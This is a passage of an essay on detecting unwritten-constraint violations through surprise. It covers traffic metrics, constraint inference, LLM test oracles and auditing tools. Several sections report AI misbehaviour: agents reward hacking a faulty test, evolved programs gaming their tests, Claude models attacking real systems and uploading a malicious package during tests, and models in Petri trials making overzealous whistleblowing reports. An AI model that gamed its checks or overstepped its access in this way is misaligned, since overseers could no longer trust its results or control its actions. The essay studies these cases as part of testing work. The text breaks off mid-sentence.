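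*Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics* (Mao, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, reports a larger test. Mao applied the measures to cars cutting in on German motorways and compared them with time headway, the time a car needs to cover the gap to the car in front. Surprise or headway flagged 1,225 events, and both flagged 941 of them. Against manual labels of risky cut-ins, headway had an average precision of 0.982 (1 would be perfect), ahead of Antithesis at 0.949, Bayesian surprise at 0.912 and Residual Information at 0.781. Mao replaced the learned predictor with the assumption that cars keep a constant velocity, so this isn't a full test of the Waymo method.

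Other work uses learned surprise to pick out interesting scenes from long recordings. Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, alter one road user's recorded or future behaviour and measure how much the predictions for the others change:

$$S(\xi) = D\big(F(\xi),\, F(G(\xi))\big),$$

where $\xi$ is the scene, $G$ the alteration, $F$ the predictor and $D$ a distance between two sets of predictions. If one car's sudden braking would force everyone else to react, the score is high, even if nobody actually brakes. To check the scores, Ding and colleagues asked people which of two scenes was more interactive and trained a second model on the answers. Their best version had a correlation of more than 0.82 with that model, and it rated fewer than 10 per cent of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, as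 significantly interactive.

*Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2026) ranks scenes by how badly a model predicts a compressed description of the next 2.5 seconds. The nine highest-ranked scenes show busy junctions, turning cars and people crossing the road. Even a car slowing smoothly as it approaches a junction gets a high score, because in the training data this usually preceded something complicated. The model's surprise therefore indicates how hard a scene is to predict, and every driver in a high-scoring scene may be driving well.

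*A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) tries to account for context by treating a conflict as an extreme case of ordinary interaction in that context. For example, a three-metre gap that is normal in a queue is extreme on a motorway. This approach gave effective collision warnings in preliminary experiments on car-following and lane changes. At Waymo, Engström, Liu and colleagues also use surprise in a framework for modelling when people react, described in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*. Waymo (2026) describes an automated model of a human driver that serves as a standard for its cars.

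### Inferring a constraint from the routes people avoid

A predictor of this kind gives the exit cell a low probability but does not produce an explicit rule. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) describes a method that does. It starts with a *nominal model* of what people could do and what they are trying to achieve, then looks for the constraint that best explains why a set of demonstrations differs from the model's predictions. For example, a general model of cars might allow speeds of up to 500 kilometres an hour. If nobody on a particular road drives faster than 100, even though everyone is in a hurry, there is probably a speed limit.

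Each possible route $\xi$ has a reward $R(\xi)$, which is higher for shorter routes if people want to save distance. The method assumes that people choose a route with a probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, so they usually take good routes but sometimes take worse ones. If $D$ is a set of $N$ demonstrated routes and all of them respect the constraint $C$, their likelihood is

$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{\xi \in D} e^{R(\xi)},$$

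where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R(\xi)}$ over all the routes that $C$ allows. If any demonstrated route breaks $C$, the likelihood is zero.

The product is the same for every constraint that the demonstrations respect, so the best constraint is the one that makes $Z(C)$ smallest. It excludes the routes with the most total probability under the nominal model, without excluding any route that people took. If the excluded routes have a total probability of $q$, $Z(C)$ is multiplied by $1-q$ and the likelihood by $(1-q)^{-N}$.

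In the corridor, a "route" is a trolley run with its stops. Forbidding a cell where the nominal model predicts a stop in 5 per cent of runs makes 50 runs without a stop there 13 times as likely (1 divided by the 0.077 calculated above). Forbidding the little-used corner makes 50 runs without a stop there only 1.7 times as likely. But a permitted cell with the same predicted rate as the exit also gets a factor of 13 if it happens to stay empty, and only more runs can tell the two apart.

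Excluding an unused route always increases the likelihood of the demonstrations, so without some limit the method would forbid everything that nobody happened to do. Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time, starting with the best, and stop when the next would bring the predicted routes only slightly closer to the demonstrated ones. They tested this on a simulated grid of 81 squares with 100 demonstrations. The constraints it inferred matched real ones, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and hardly any routes would have gone that way even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, it inferred many constraints that did not exist.

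In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers learned which routes people prefer from their recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also wrongly inferred three constraints that didn't exist. A hospital would rarely have such a good baseline, because it would need a log from before the emergency exit existed.

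Later work built on this method, beginning with *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A basic difficulty is that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Porters may avoid a cell because they must keep it clear, or because there is a cold draught. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), methods therefore generally assume the rewards are known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version of Scobee and Sastry's formula with an explicit penalty on the size of the constraint set.

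*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) extends the approach to several objectives, and *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses experts' behaviour to keep a learning system safe. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) learns a collision-avoidance constraint for a quadcopter and a swimming robot without examples of unsafe behaviour. This case is the most useful to a tester, because a log of careful porters also contains no examples of blocked exits. All of these methods learn the constraint from demonstrators who already respect it.

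### What the state of a room reveals

Even if a hospital keeps no log, the state in which people have left its corridor is a record of sorts. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) give the example of a household robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door. A vase is in the way, and Alice forgets to tell the robot not to break it. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care to avoid it.

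Their algorithm asks how likely the current state $s_0$ would be if Alice had various preferences $\theta$. It cannot see what she did, so it adds up all the pasts that could have led to this state:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$

It then chooses the preferences that make the state most likely. Suppose a person who doesn't care about vases breaks this one on a tenth of walks through the room. After 50 walks, the probability that it was still intact would be 0.005, whereas a careful person would almost certainly have left it whole. The carpet, by contrast, looks the same whether or not Alice likes walking on it, so the robot learns almost nothing from its state.

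Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated rooms. In one, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running, and the robot delivered the other battery even when its instructions mentioned only the door. Two simpler methods, which penalised changes to the room or the loss of future options, counted using a battery as damage, so the robot let the train stop.

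The algorithm failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm gave it almost no weight and the robot broke it. The robot avoided this vase with both simpler methods. It also avoided the vase with the original algorithm when the researchers left out Alice's starting position, because the calculation then included pasts in which she might have walked into the vase. The diagonal move in Scobee and Sastry's grid was missed for the same reason. In both cases, nobody had any reason to do the forbidden thing, so its absence was no evidence of a rule.

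Records of ordinary behaviour can't tell us whether people would mind something that nobody does. This is a serious limitation for tests of robots, which do things that people would never think of doing. A porter doesn't leave a trolley in a doorway for six hours or reverse down the corridor at top speed, so we can't learn from the log or the building whether people on the ward would mind. Shah and colleagues mention a related gap. People want the air to contain oxygen, but it does so without their effort, so an algorithm that infers preferences from the results of human effort will not discover this one.

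The method also assumes that the robot knows how the world works and that someone has listed the relevant features, such as the number of broken vases. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), relaxes some of these assumptions by simulating backwards from the observed state, but concludes that information recovered this way cannot fully replace other guidance about what people want.

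### Recordings in which nearly everyone survives

Driving recordings contain very few crashes, because crashes are rare and the trained drivers who collect the data usually brake or swerve in time. A model trained on these recordings therefore learns from many dangerous situations, nearly all of which end without a crash.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measures the effect on *world models*, programs that generate video of how a traffic scene will continue. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison took 100 dashcam recordings in which the car with the camera was in a collision. They started each model at four points, about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact, and gave it the image at that moment and the path the car actually took. The model had to predict how the other road users would move. People who did not know which model had made a video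 then judged whether it showed a collision.

Two existing models, Vista and GEM, rarely generated the collision from any of the four starting points, although they did so more often when the starting point was closer to the collision. Starting half a second before it, Vista generated the collision in 9 per cent of scenes and GEM in 12 per cent. In one scene, where a van was crossing the car's path, Vista made the van vanish, and GEM stopped the car even though its input specified that the car kept moving. In nearly two-thirds of the scenes, the models either changed the car's own path, as GEM did here, or kept the gap between the vehicles from closing.

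The researchers also trained a new model on a roughly equal mix of ordinary driving and accident videos, and tested all three models on clips without collisions.

| Model | Shows the collision 0.5 seconds before impact (100 scenes) | Shows a false collision in ordinary clips from the accident collection (50 clips) |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% |
| New model, trained partly on accidents | 86% | 8% |

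On 100 further clips from nuScenes, none of the models showed a false collision more than 1 per cent of the time, so the new model had not simply learned to predict crashes everywhere. It also did better in six trials with a real van and a pedestrian dummy on a cart, where the choice between driving on and braking was based on each model's videos. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model's videos led to the right choice, braking, at all 30 decision points, and Vista's did so at 30 per cent of them. Before the crossing, the new model's videos led to needless braking at three of 30 points and Vista's at none.

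It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the accident videos. The new model's training also gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users, and the study does not include a version trained the same way but without the accident videos. But ordinary uncertainty about the future does not easily explain why Vista and GEM fail half a second before impact.

Whether this bias harms a search for failures depends on how the tester uses the model. A model that makes vans vanish is dangerous as a simulator, because the search will never produce the crash the tester is looking for. The same bias can help when the model is used as a reference, since a model trained only on safe endings gives a real crash a low probability and so a high surprise. Adding accidents to the training data can reverse both effects. Crash clips made up 41 per cent of the new model's training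 samples, which makes it a better simulator, but if a tester used it as a reference for normal driving, collisions would score as far less surprising than they should.

### Detectors that use a classifier

Even a log that encodes the constraint is of little use if the detector extracts the wrong information from it. Many detectors rely on a classifier, a network trained to sort normal items into categories, rather than modelling the normal data directly. They flag an item if the classifier is unsure of its category or if its *features*, the numbers the network calculates on the way to an answer, are far from those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither test shows whether an item comes from a different source than the training data. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently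 classify an aeroplane as one or the other, because it never needed to learn what distinguishes either animal from an aeroplane.

Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. A standard feature-based detector scored 0.537 at identifying the dogs as outliers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network's features for dogs were much like its features for cats, so no measure of distance between features could reliably separate them. To find the limit for larger networks, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both normal pictures and outliers, although a real detector would not have the outliers in advance. Even this classifier could not distinguish some outliers from normal pictures.

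Some features do separate the two groups. Choosing the most useful ones improved the detector by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best choice for one kind of outlier made the detector worse at finding others. So an engineer would have to know what the outliers look like to pick the right features.

The detectors based on uncertainty did no better. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 per cent of normal pictures passed, and across 14 networks more than 60 per cent of the outliers passed as well. A classifier's predictions can also be uncertain for normal pictures, for instance when they show two objects with different labels. Methods that measure uncertainty about a network's parameters can get worse with more data, because this uncertainty shrinks as normal data accumulate, while outliers remain just as possible.

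Adding a category for "anything else" helps only partly, because a network can still accept outliers that don't resemble the examples in that category. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters, which are closer to porcupines. They also argue against density models of normal data, because a likelihood ratio needs a density for the outliers too.

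Suppose an engineer at the hospital trains a network on the porters' log to predict whether a trolley is going to the ward or the pharmacy. A robot waiting in front of the exit may be facing the ward and carrying the ward's medicines, so the network predicts the ward with high confidence and all its features look ordinary. The log encodes the constraint that the exit stays clear, because the exit cell is always empty. But this fact isn't needed to tell the two destinations apart, so a detector that relies on the network may be unable to use it.

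### Violations in the log

So far the porters have kept the exit clear in every run. Suppose instead that in 1 per cent of runs, someone in a hurry briefly leaves the trolley there. Scobee and Sastry's method gives a constraint a likelihood of zero if even one demonstration breaks it, so a single such stop would rule out the constraint that the exit must stay clear. They acknowledge this weakness and suggest relaxing the requirement in future work. More data solved the problem of cells that are empty by chance, but it makes this problem worse because a larger set of runs is more likely to include such a stop.

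| Runs in the log | Permitted cells still empty by chance, on average | Chance that the log contains a stop at the exit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 63% |
| 200 | 0.0005 | 87% |

A method that compares frequencies works better. In 200 runs, each permitted cell would be expected to have about ten stops, and the exit would have about two. A permitted cell would have that few only about one time in 400, so the exit would still look unusual.

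This tolerance ends when a violation is as common as each permitted behaviour. If porters leave the trolley in front of the exit in 5 per cent of runs, a robot that waits there has a Shannon surprise of 4.3 bits, the same as in any of the 15 permitted cells, and more runs won't change that. If the violation is more common than the correct behaviour, the correct behaviour gets the higher surprise. For example, a predictor that learns from a road where nearly everyone speeds will give its highest surprise to a driver who keeps to the speed limit.

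The state of a room can mislead in the same way. If a linen cart happens to be in front of the exit on the day the robot arrives, an algorithm like the one Shah and colleagues built may infer that the staff want it there. Engineers can remove such cases before they use a record as a reference, but finding them takes someone who already knows that the exit should be clear.

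## Can people or language models supply the missing expectation?

People can supply much of the missing expectation, because they know many rules they have never stated and often notice when something breaks one. Language models have picked up part of this knowledge from text and can process far more runs than a person. But a person may not think of the relevant rule when it is needed, and a language model may generate a rule that does not hold.

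### How people notice what they did not predict

If a colleague has told a nurse that the hospital robot always waits by the ward door, finding it in front of the emergency exit contradicts a specific belief. Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel call such an event *misexpected* in *Surprise*, an encyclopedia article on the psychology of surprise. In their example, Mary is waiting for Bob in her office and hears a knock, but Bill comes in.

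Mary may be surprised to see Bill even if she was expecting nobody, because she believes he is at a conference abroad. Reisenzein and colleagues call this *unexpected in the strict sense*, meaning that it contradicts only background beliefs she was not thinking about at the time. The nurse is probably in the same position. She has never considered where the robot should wait, but she knows that people must be able to get out in a fire.

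According to Reisenzein and colleagues, people organise their knowledge into *schemas*, which are informal theories about objects, events and situations. An unconscious process compares the active schemas with new information and produces surprise if the mismatch is large enough. An event can activate the schema it contradicts. This would explain why a nurse listing what a robot must not do might leave out blocking emergency exits, yet object at once when she sees one blocked. Testers should therefore show her the robot's runs as well as ask her for rules.

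A nurse can also answer questions that can't be answered from the porters' log, because people get their beliefs from reasoning and from what others tell them, as well as from experience. For example, the log doesn't show whether anyone would mind a trolley left in a doorway for six hours, but a nurse who has sat through a fire-safety talk knows that she would.

Her surprise wears off, however. On this account, surprise serves to bring schemas into line with events, so if the robot is at the exit every night, she will come to expect it there. Testers should show runs to people who are not yet used to the robot and ask them directly whether anything surprised them. Surprised people often don't raise their eyebrows or show other outward signs, so their own report is still the most direct measure.

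### Expectations that form after the event

People sometimes have an expectation before an event, as when Mary believes that Bill is abroad and he then comes in. But Kahneman and Miller (1986) argued in *Norm Theory* that the norm against which people judge an event often doesn't exist until the event has happened. The event brings alternatives to mind, some remembered and some imagined, and people compare it with those.

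One of their examples is Marty, who is fond of his aunt and tends to show his feelings. Someone who knows this may be surprised that he doesn't cry at her funeral, even though Marty rarely cries and nobody else there is crying. Judging by past occasions, he was unlikely to cry, but the observer compares him with an imagined Marty who does. In another example, a diner sees a guest at the next table taste the soup and wince. When a second guest tastes it and stifles a cry, the diner finds this normal without having predicted it, because the second guest's reaction reminds the diner of the first's.

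The theory includes a measure of normality. The alternatives that come to mind make some values of an attribute, such as the robot's waiting place, more available than others. If $A(v)$ is the total availability of the value $v$, its normality is

$$N(v) = \frac{A(v)}{\max_{v'} A(v')},$$

so the value that comes to mind most easily scores 1. Suppose that when the nurse sees the robot at the exit, the ward door has an availability of 8 in her mind and the exit an availability of 1. The exit then has a normality of 1/8. Residual Information, which Dinparastdjadid and colleagues proposed for traffic, is the logarithm of this kind of ratio turned upside down, with predicted probabilities instead of availabilities. Here it would be 3 bits. The traffic model calculates its probabilities before the car moves, while the nurse's availabilities arise after she has seen the robot.

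The best objection to the claim that a search needs a reference model is that an event may create its own norm. If it does, engineers could run the search first, and whoever looks at the results would form the expectation then.

As the objection says, nobody has to write down or calculate the expectation beforehand. But people retrieve the alternatives from memory or construct them from knowledge they had before the event. An observer who had never met Marty would not be surprised by his dry eyes. If Marty had disliked his aunt, his friends would remember him differently and would not be surprised either, so their memory encodes the expectation. The data processing inequality also holds whether somebody works out the expectation a year before the run or a second after it. Kahneman and Miller accept that any advance expectations become part of the norm.

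Their theory also gives testers a reason not to rely on one person's quick impression. An event that nobody anticipated still seems normal if it brings no strong alternatives to mind. When people imagine alternatives, they change some features and leave others fixed. A nurse who watches the robot wait at the exit may imagine it waiting somewhere else, or waiting in the same place for less time. In the second case she will report a slow robot and miss the blocked exit. The order of the runs may matter too, because if she has just seen the robot block a doorway, the wait at the exit might remind her of that run and seem less odd, as with the second guest and the soup.

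Experimental support is stronger for some parts of the theory than for others. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) replicated three classic experiments with 684 participants, who associated more regret with a bad outcome when it followed an exception to someone's routine. This result supports the link between normality and emotion, but the experiments did not test whether the norm forms after the event.

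### Faults that only the researchers noticed

People working in evolutionary computing have noticed many odd results in their searches. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers for such stories and published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and describe it as part of the experimenter's subjective experience.

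In one story, a program that repairs software by evolution had to fix a faulty sorting routine. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The evolved repair made the routine return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The researchers had assumed that the output would contain the same numbers as the input, but the tests didn't check this, so the repair got a perfect score and a person had to notice the fault.

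In another case, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them by how fast they moved over the ground. He hoped for legs or a snake-like crawl, but evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. Again, the score was excellent, and only Sims knew that he had not meant falling to count.

The stories cannot show how often people miss such faults, because a fault nobody noticed would not have become a story. Lehman and colleagues also warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. The flaw in the sorting test is obvious once you have read about the empty list, but the people who wrote the test had not seen it.

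### A driver who never looks away

Nobody can watch every simulated run, so engineers at Waymo built a model to supply the human expectation. The model, NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), estimates how a sober, awake driver who is watching the road would respond when another road user does something dangerous.

The model assumes that drivers respond to surprise. For each type of situation, people write down what a driver expects at first, for instance that the car ahead will keep going, and what the driver then has to realise, for instance that it is braking. Two people watch a recording and mark when the first surprising evidence appears and when the evidence becomes conclusive. If $R$ is the number of seconds between these two moments, the response time in seconds is

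$$T = 0.63 + 0.47R.$$

Waymo's researchers fitted this line to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes. The model driver responds after 0.63 seconds if the car ahead brakes so hard that the evidence is conclusive at once, and after 1.57 seconds if the evidence takes two seconds to build up.

People's expectations enter the model through these marks. Brake lights count as surprising on an open motorway but not in front of a red signal. Expectations also enter through the choice of drivers, because the researchers left out 14 events in which the driver had looked away and one in which the driver was drowsy. NIEON is therefore a standard for how people ought to drive, and glancing at a phone does not count as normal, however common it is.

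Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) describes NIEON as a driver who "simply does not exist in the human population". In simulations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, the model avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and Waymo's own system avoided 75 per cent. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that, for Waymo to consider its software ready, the software has to do at least about as well as NIEON in each group of related scenarios. It does not have to do better in every scenario, partly because NIEON has an unfair advantage. The program tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts whichever turns out best, while a real driver has to choose one.

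These tests cover only situations in which another road user starts the conflict and the car has to respond urgently. The comparison with NIEON would not detect a problem with a car that parks across the entrance of a fire station, because no collision occurs.

Waymo (2026) has since introduced a successor, ReD, which needs no hand annotation and also models how a driver avoids getting into a conflict in the first place. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind it. The simulated driver in that paper imagines many paths another vehicle might take and gives more weight to those that follow traffic norms. At each step, it estimates how badly its current plan is now likely to turn out and adds this to a running total of surprise. When the total reaches a threshold, the driver looks for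 a new plan.

People still supply the norms, although the program calculates the surprise. Schumann and colleagues chose norms separately for each scenario, such as vehicles staying in their lane or yielding to those with the right of way. They also specified the driver's preferences, such as keeping a certain speed and a safe distance. They consider a general set of norms feasible but, to save computation, did not build one.

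Regulators use reference drivers too. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes two models of a "competent and careful" driver to help judge which collisions a person could have prevented. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, take "careful" to mean recognising risks in time and "competent" to mean handling critical situations skilfully. They warn that an overcautious reference driver would make automated cars less useful as transport.

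Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared the two UN models with real people. They simulated 38 real near-crashes in which a car had suddenly cut in front of an American volunteer's car, and replaced the volunteer's braking with each model's response. Without any response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

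| | First UN model | Second UN model |
|---|---|---|
| How it decides to brake | Waits 1.15 seconds after the other car drifts 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, then brakes if a collision is less than 2 seconds away | Predicts both cars' paths and brakes in proportion to the risk |
| Timing compared with the volunteers | Later in 27 of the 34 cases in which it braked, typically by half a second | Earlier in 28 of 38 cases, typically by 0.7 seconds |
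| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The first model crashed when the other car moved sideways quickly, because its delay is the same however urgent the situation is. The second reacted to small sideways movements that the volunteers ignored, and once braked for a vehicle two lanes away. The volunteers had avoided all 38 collisions, although two-thirds of them were under 35 and, as far as Olleja and colleagues could tell, they were not an especially careful group.

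A reference driver who brakes too late could lead regulators to approve a car that crashes where people would not, and one who brakes too early could make a crash that no person could have prevented look preventable. Olleja and colleagues also found that the earlier evaluation of the UN models had used only everyday driving, and they demand that engineers compare a reference driver with real people in dangerous situations. They did not test NIEON, which does take account of how quickly a danger develops, but their demand applies to NIEON and ReD as well.

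### Where a language model's verdict comes from

A reference driver covers one kind of expectation in one setting. Language models cover far more, because they are trained on text in which people describe, regulate and complain about almost everything. Given the sentence "the robot waited for 90 seconds in front of the emergency exit", a model may well flag it as a problem, even though the hospital's specification has no rule against it.

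The model can then supply the general knowledge that exits must stay clear, which somebody would otherwise have to add by hand, but it still needs to be given the exit's location. If the description reads "the robot waited in cell 9", all 4 bits about that location are missing. Somebody also has to tell the model that the ward staff park a linen cart in a certain cell every morning.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal's review of 83 studies, sorts such verdicts by their *source of authority*, meaning what one would cite to defend a pass or a fail. It expands the four kinds of oracle that Barr and colleagues described into seven sources.

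| Source of authority | What the verdict rests on | Studies with this as the main source |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A written description of what the program should do | 35 |
| Current implementation | The code, or the tests that already exist for it | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | What the language model learned in training | 17 |
| A person | Criteria that somebody supplies for this particular judgment | 7 |
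| Another implementation | Agreement with a separate program | 5 |
| An earlier version | What the program did before | 2 |
| General signs of failure | Crashes or malformed output | 0 |

In 42 of the 83 studies, the oracle uses no external specification. The model's own knowledge is the new category and matters most for unwritten constraints. Mughal and Bilal found it mainly in programs that generate checks for ordinary software and in tests of interactive or visual systems such as mobile apps. They suggest that testers of interactive systems rely on it because they often have no specification to use instead.

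The usual label, "LLM as a judge", does not specify where the model's expectations come from. Of the 22 studies that used a model this way, nine relied mainly on the model's own knowledge and eight on a specification. If the model rejects the robot's wait at the exit, the engineers need to know whether it applied a hospital rule it was given or its general idea of hospitals. They can check a verdict based on a given rule against a document, but one based on the model's general idea can be wrong without any sign of the error.

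Language models agree with people fairly well on some driving questions. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) used the language model GLM-4.7 to score answers about what would have happened if a traffic scene had gone differently. Three researchers scored the same answers without seeing the model's scores. The correlation between the model's scores and the researchers' average was about 0.8, and the typical difference was 1.2 points out of 10. However, the model and the researchers used the same list of criteria, including safety awareness and physical plausibility, so the experiment does not show that the model would have produced those criteria unprompted.

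### Models that choose what to look at

Language models can also guide the search. In *OMNI* (2023), Zhang and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, the inventors of novelty search, used one to choose tasks for a program that learns by trial and error. Such a program can always find another trivial variation to practise, and a formula for novelty or progress may keep rewarding these variations. OMNI therefore asks a language model which tasks a person would find interesting, given what the program can already do. Programs trained this way learned more than those that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

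For the hospital robot, such a model could skip a hundred waits that differ by a few centimetres and pick out the one in front of a door. This would help the search produce a violation that a person can recognise. But the model would judge only whether a run deserves attention, so it might rate a wait in front of a vending machine just as highly.

Automated auditing tools also score the behaviour they elicit. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses one language model to test another. A person writes a short instruction, such as one to find out whether the tested model will deceive its employer. An auditor model invents a situation, plays the users and simulates the software tools that the tested model tries to use. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it on a list of concerns such as deception. Petri 2.0, from 2026, adds measures to keep the tested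 model from detecting that it is being tested.

In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 models. Some models reported their employers for wrongdoing even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. They seem to have done so because the situation resembled a story about a corporate scandal.

Petri's users choose the topics and the list of concerns, so much of what the judge detects comes from people. The judge's training fills in the details, such as whether a misleading silence counts as deception. If users add a vague item such as "anything a reasonable person would object to", the verdict depends much more on that training. Researchers can measure how much such a judge misses by auditing models that were deliberately altered to have a hidden fault the researchers know about.

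### Invented rules and shared gaps

A judge that relies on its own knowledge may flag behaviour that nobody minds. It might, for example, fault a hospital robot for not sounding a tone at every door. Of the studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, 58 name hallucination, in which a model produces false statements, as a risk, and 44 observed it in their own results. 29 studies also report that the wording of the request can matter. "Did the robot complete its task safely?" and "What might a nurse complain about?" could easily produce different verdicts on the same run.

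When violations are rare, invented rules waste a lot of reviewers' time. Suppose the search produces 100,000 runs, nearly all harmless. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand gives the nurse about 100 false alarms, which she could read in a few days. If it wrongly flags one in twenty, she gets about 5,000.

Missed faults may be the bigger problem. In the review, 38 studies report oracles that were too weak to catch the errors they should, and only 11 report oracles that were too strict. These figures count reports, so they do not show how often either problem occurs. Only 13 of the 83 studies looked for missed faults directly, by planting errors to see whether the oracle would catch them, while 52 compared the oracle with one already known to be right.

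Mughal and Bilal used a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to sort 2,245 publications by written criteria, and it kept 178. Two of the researchers then checked all 178 and rejected 64. They also read a sample of 207 publications that the model had discarded and found one that it should have kept. They needed this sample to estimate how much the model had missed. A hospital could do the same by letting the judge select runs for the nurse and adding a random sample of the runs it had passed.

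Sampling matters most when the judge resembles the system under test. Suppose the robot's planner is a language model that overlooks one kind of unwritten rule in 10 per cent of cases, and the judge overlooks it equally often. If these oversights are independent, the judge catches 90 per cent of the planner's violations. If half of each model's oversights come from the same gap in their training data, the judge catches only about 47 per cent. A general comparison with human judges would not reveal this, because the judge is still right in 90 per cent of all cases and its mistakes are concentrated where the planner also goes wrong. A judge from another company may help, but the experiments on separately written programs showed that different developers' systems can share mistakes too.

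Language models used as judges also tend to rate their own output above other work that people consider equally good. A robot whose planner and judge are the same model could have this problem in addition to the shared gaps, since the judge might prefer the planner's route to the one a porter would take.

### Real companies in a simulated test

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, with the earliest incidents in April. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts, found some in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all such tests the same day. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to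 find four models* reports on a larger review that followed. One model had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and another had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library.

In many cybersecurity tests, a model is supposed to break into a system, so a break-in alone did not look like a fault. These break-ins were faults because the systems were real. The people running the tests believed that the models had no internet access, and the transcripts contained evidence against this specific belief, so the attacks were "misexpected" in the terms of Reisenzein and colleagues. But nobody could be surprised by the evidence until they looked at it, and nobody looked at the evidence of the earliest incidents for about three months.

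An automated judge might not have helped. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude "was told it was operating in a simulation without internet access". A judge given the same description would have started from the same false premise as the model it was judging. It would have needed either a reason to doubt the description or a separate record of the network traffic.

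## Is unusual behaviour the same as wrong behaviour?

Unusual behaviour is often harmless, and wrong behaviour can also be common. Claude's attacks on real companies, for instance, looked ordinary in tests where models are supposed to break into systems. A reference model built from what usually happens can therefore be accurate but a poor guide to what is allowed.

### Four cases

| | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
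|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | A driver stops at a red light | Most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit |
| **Unusual** | A Go program wins with a move that people hardly ever play | The hospital robot waits in front of the emergency exit |

A search for surprise flags a good but unusual Go move as readily as a blocked exit, and it misses common wrongdoing such as speeding. In 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times, which is a Shannon surprise of about 13 bits. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. The move would still have been surprising under a more accurate model of human play, because people really did not play that way.

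Common violations are a more serious problem for a tester, because the search gives no sign of them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test. Doing so anyway is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Agents working alone broke the rule 7 per cent of the time. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent did. Either group could serve as a reference, and they give opposite results:

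| Reference | Surprise at cheating | Surprise at following the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working alone | 3.8 bits | 0.1 bits |
| Agents that have seen an accepted cheat | 0.1 bits | 4.1 bits |

Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models Vaid tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This behaviour would be anomalous compared with that of the second group.

### How many alarms are real?

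Suppose a search runs the hospital robot 100,000 times, and 100 of the runs break an unwritten constraint. A detector flags 90 per cent of the violations and only 2 per cent of the other runs, which sounds good. It raises 90 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so the chance that an alarm is real is

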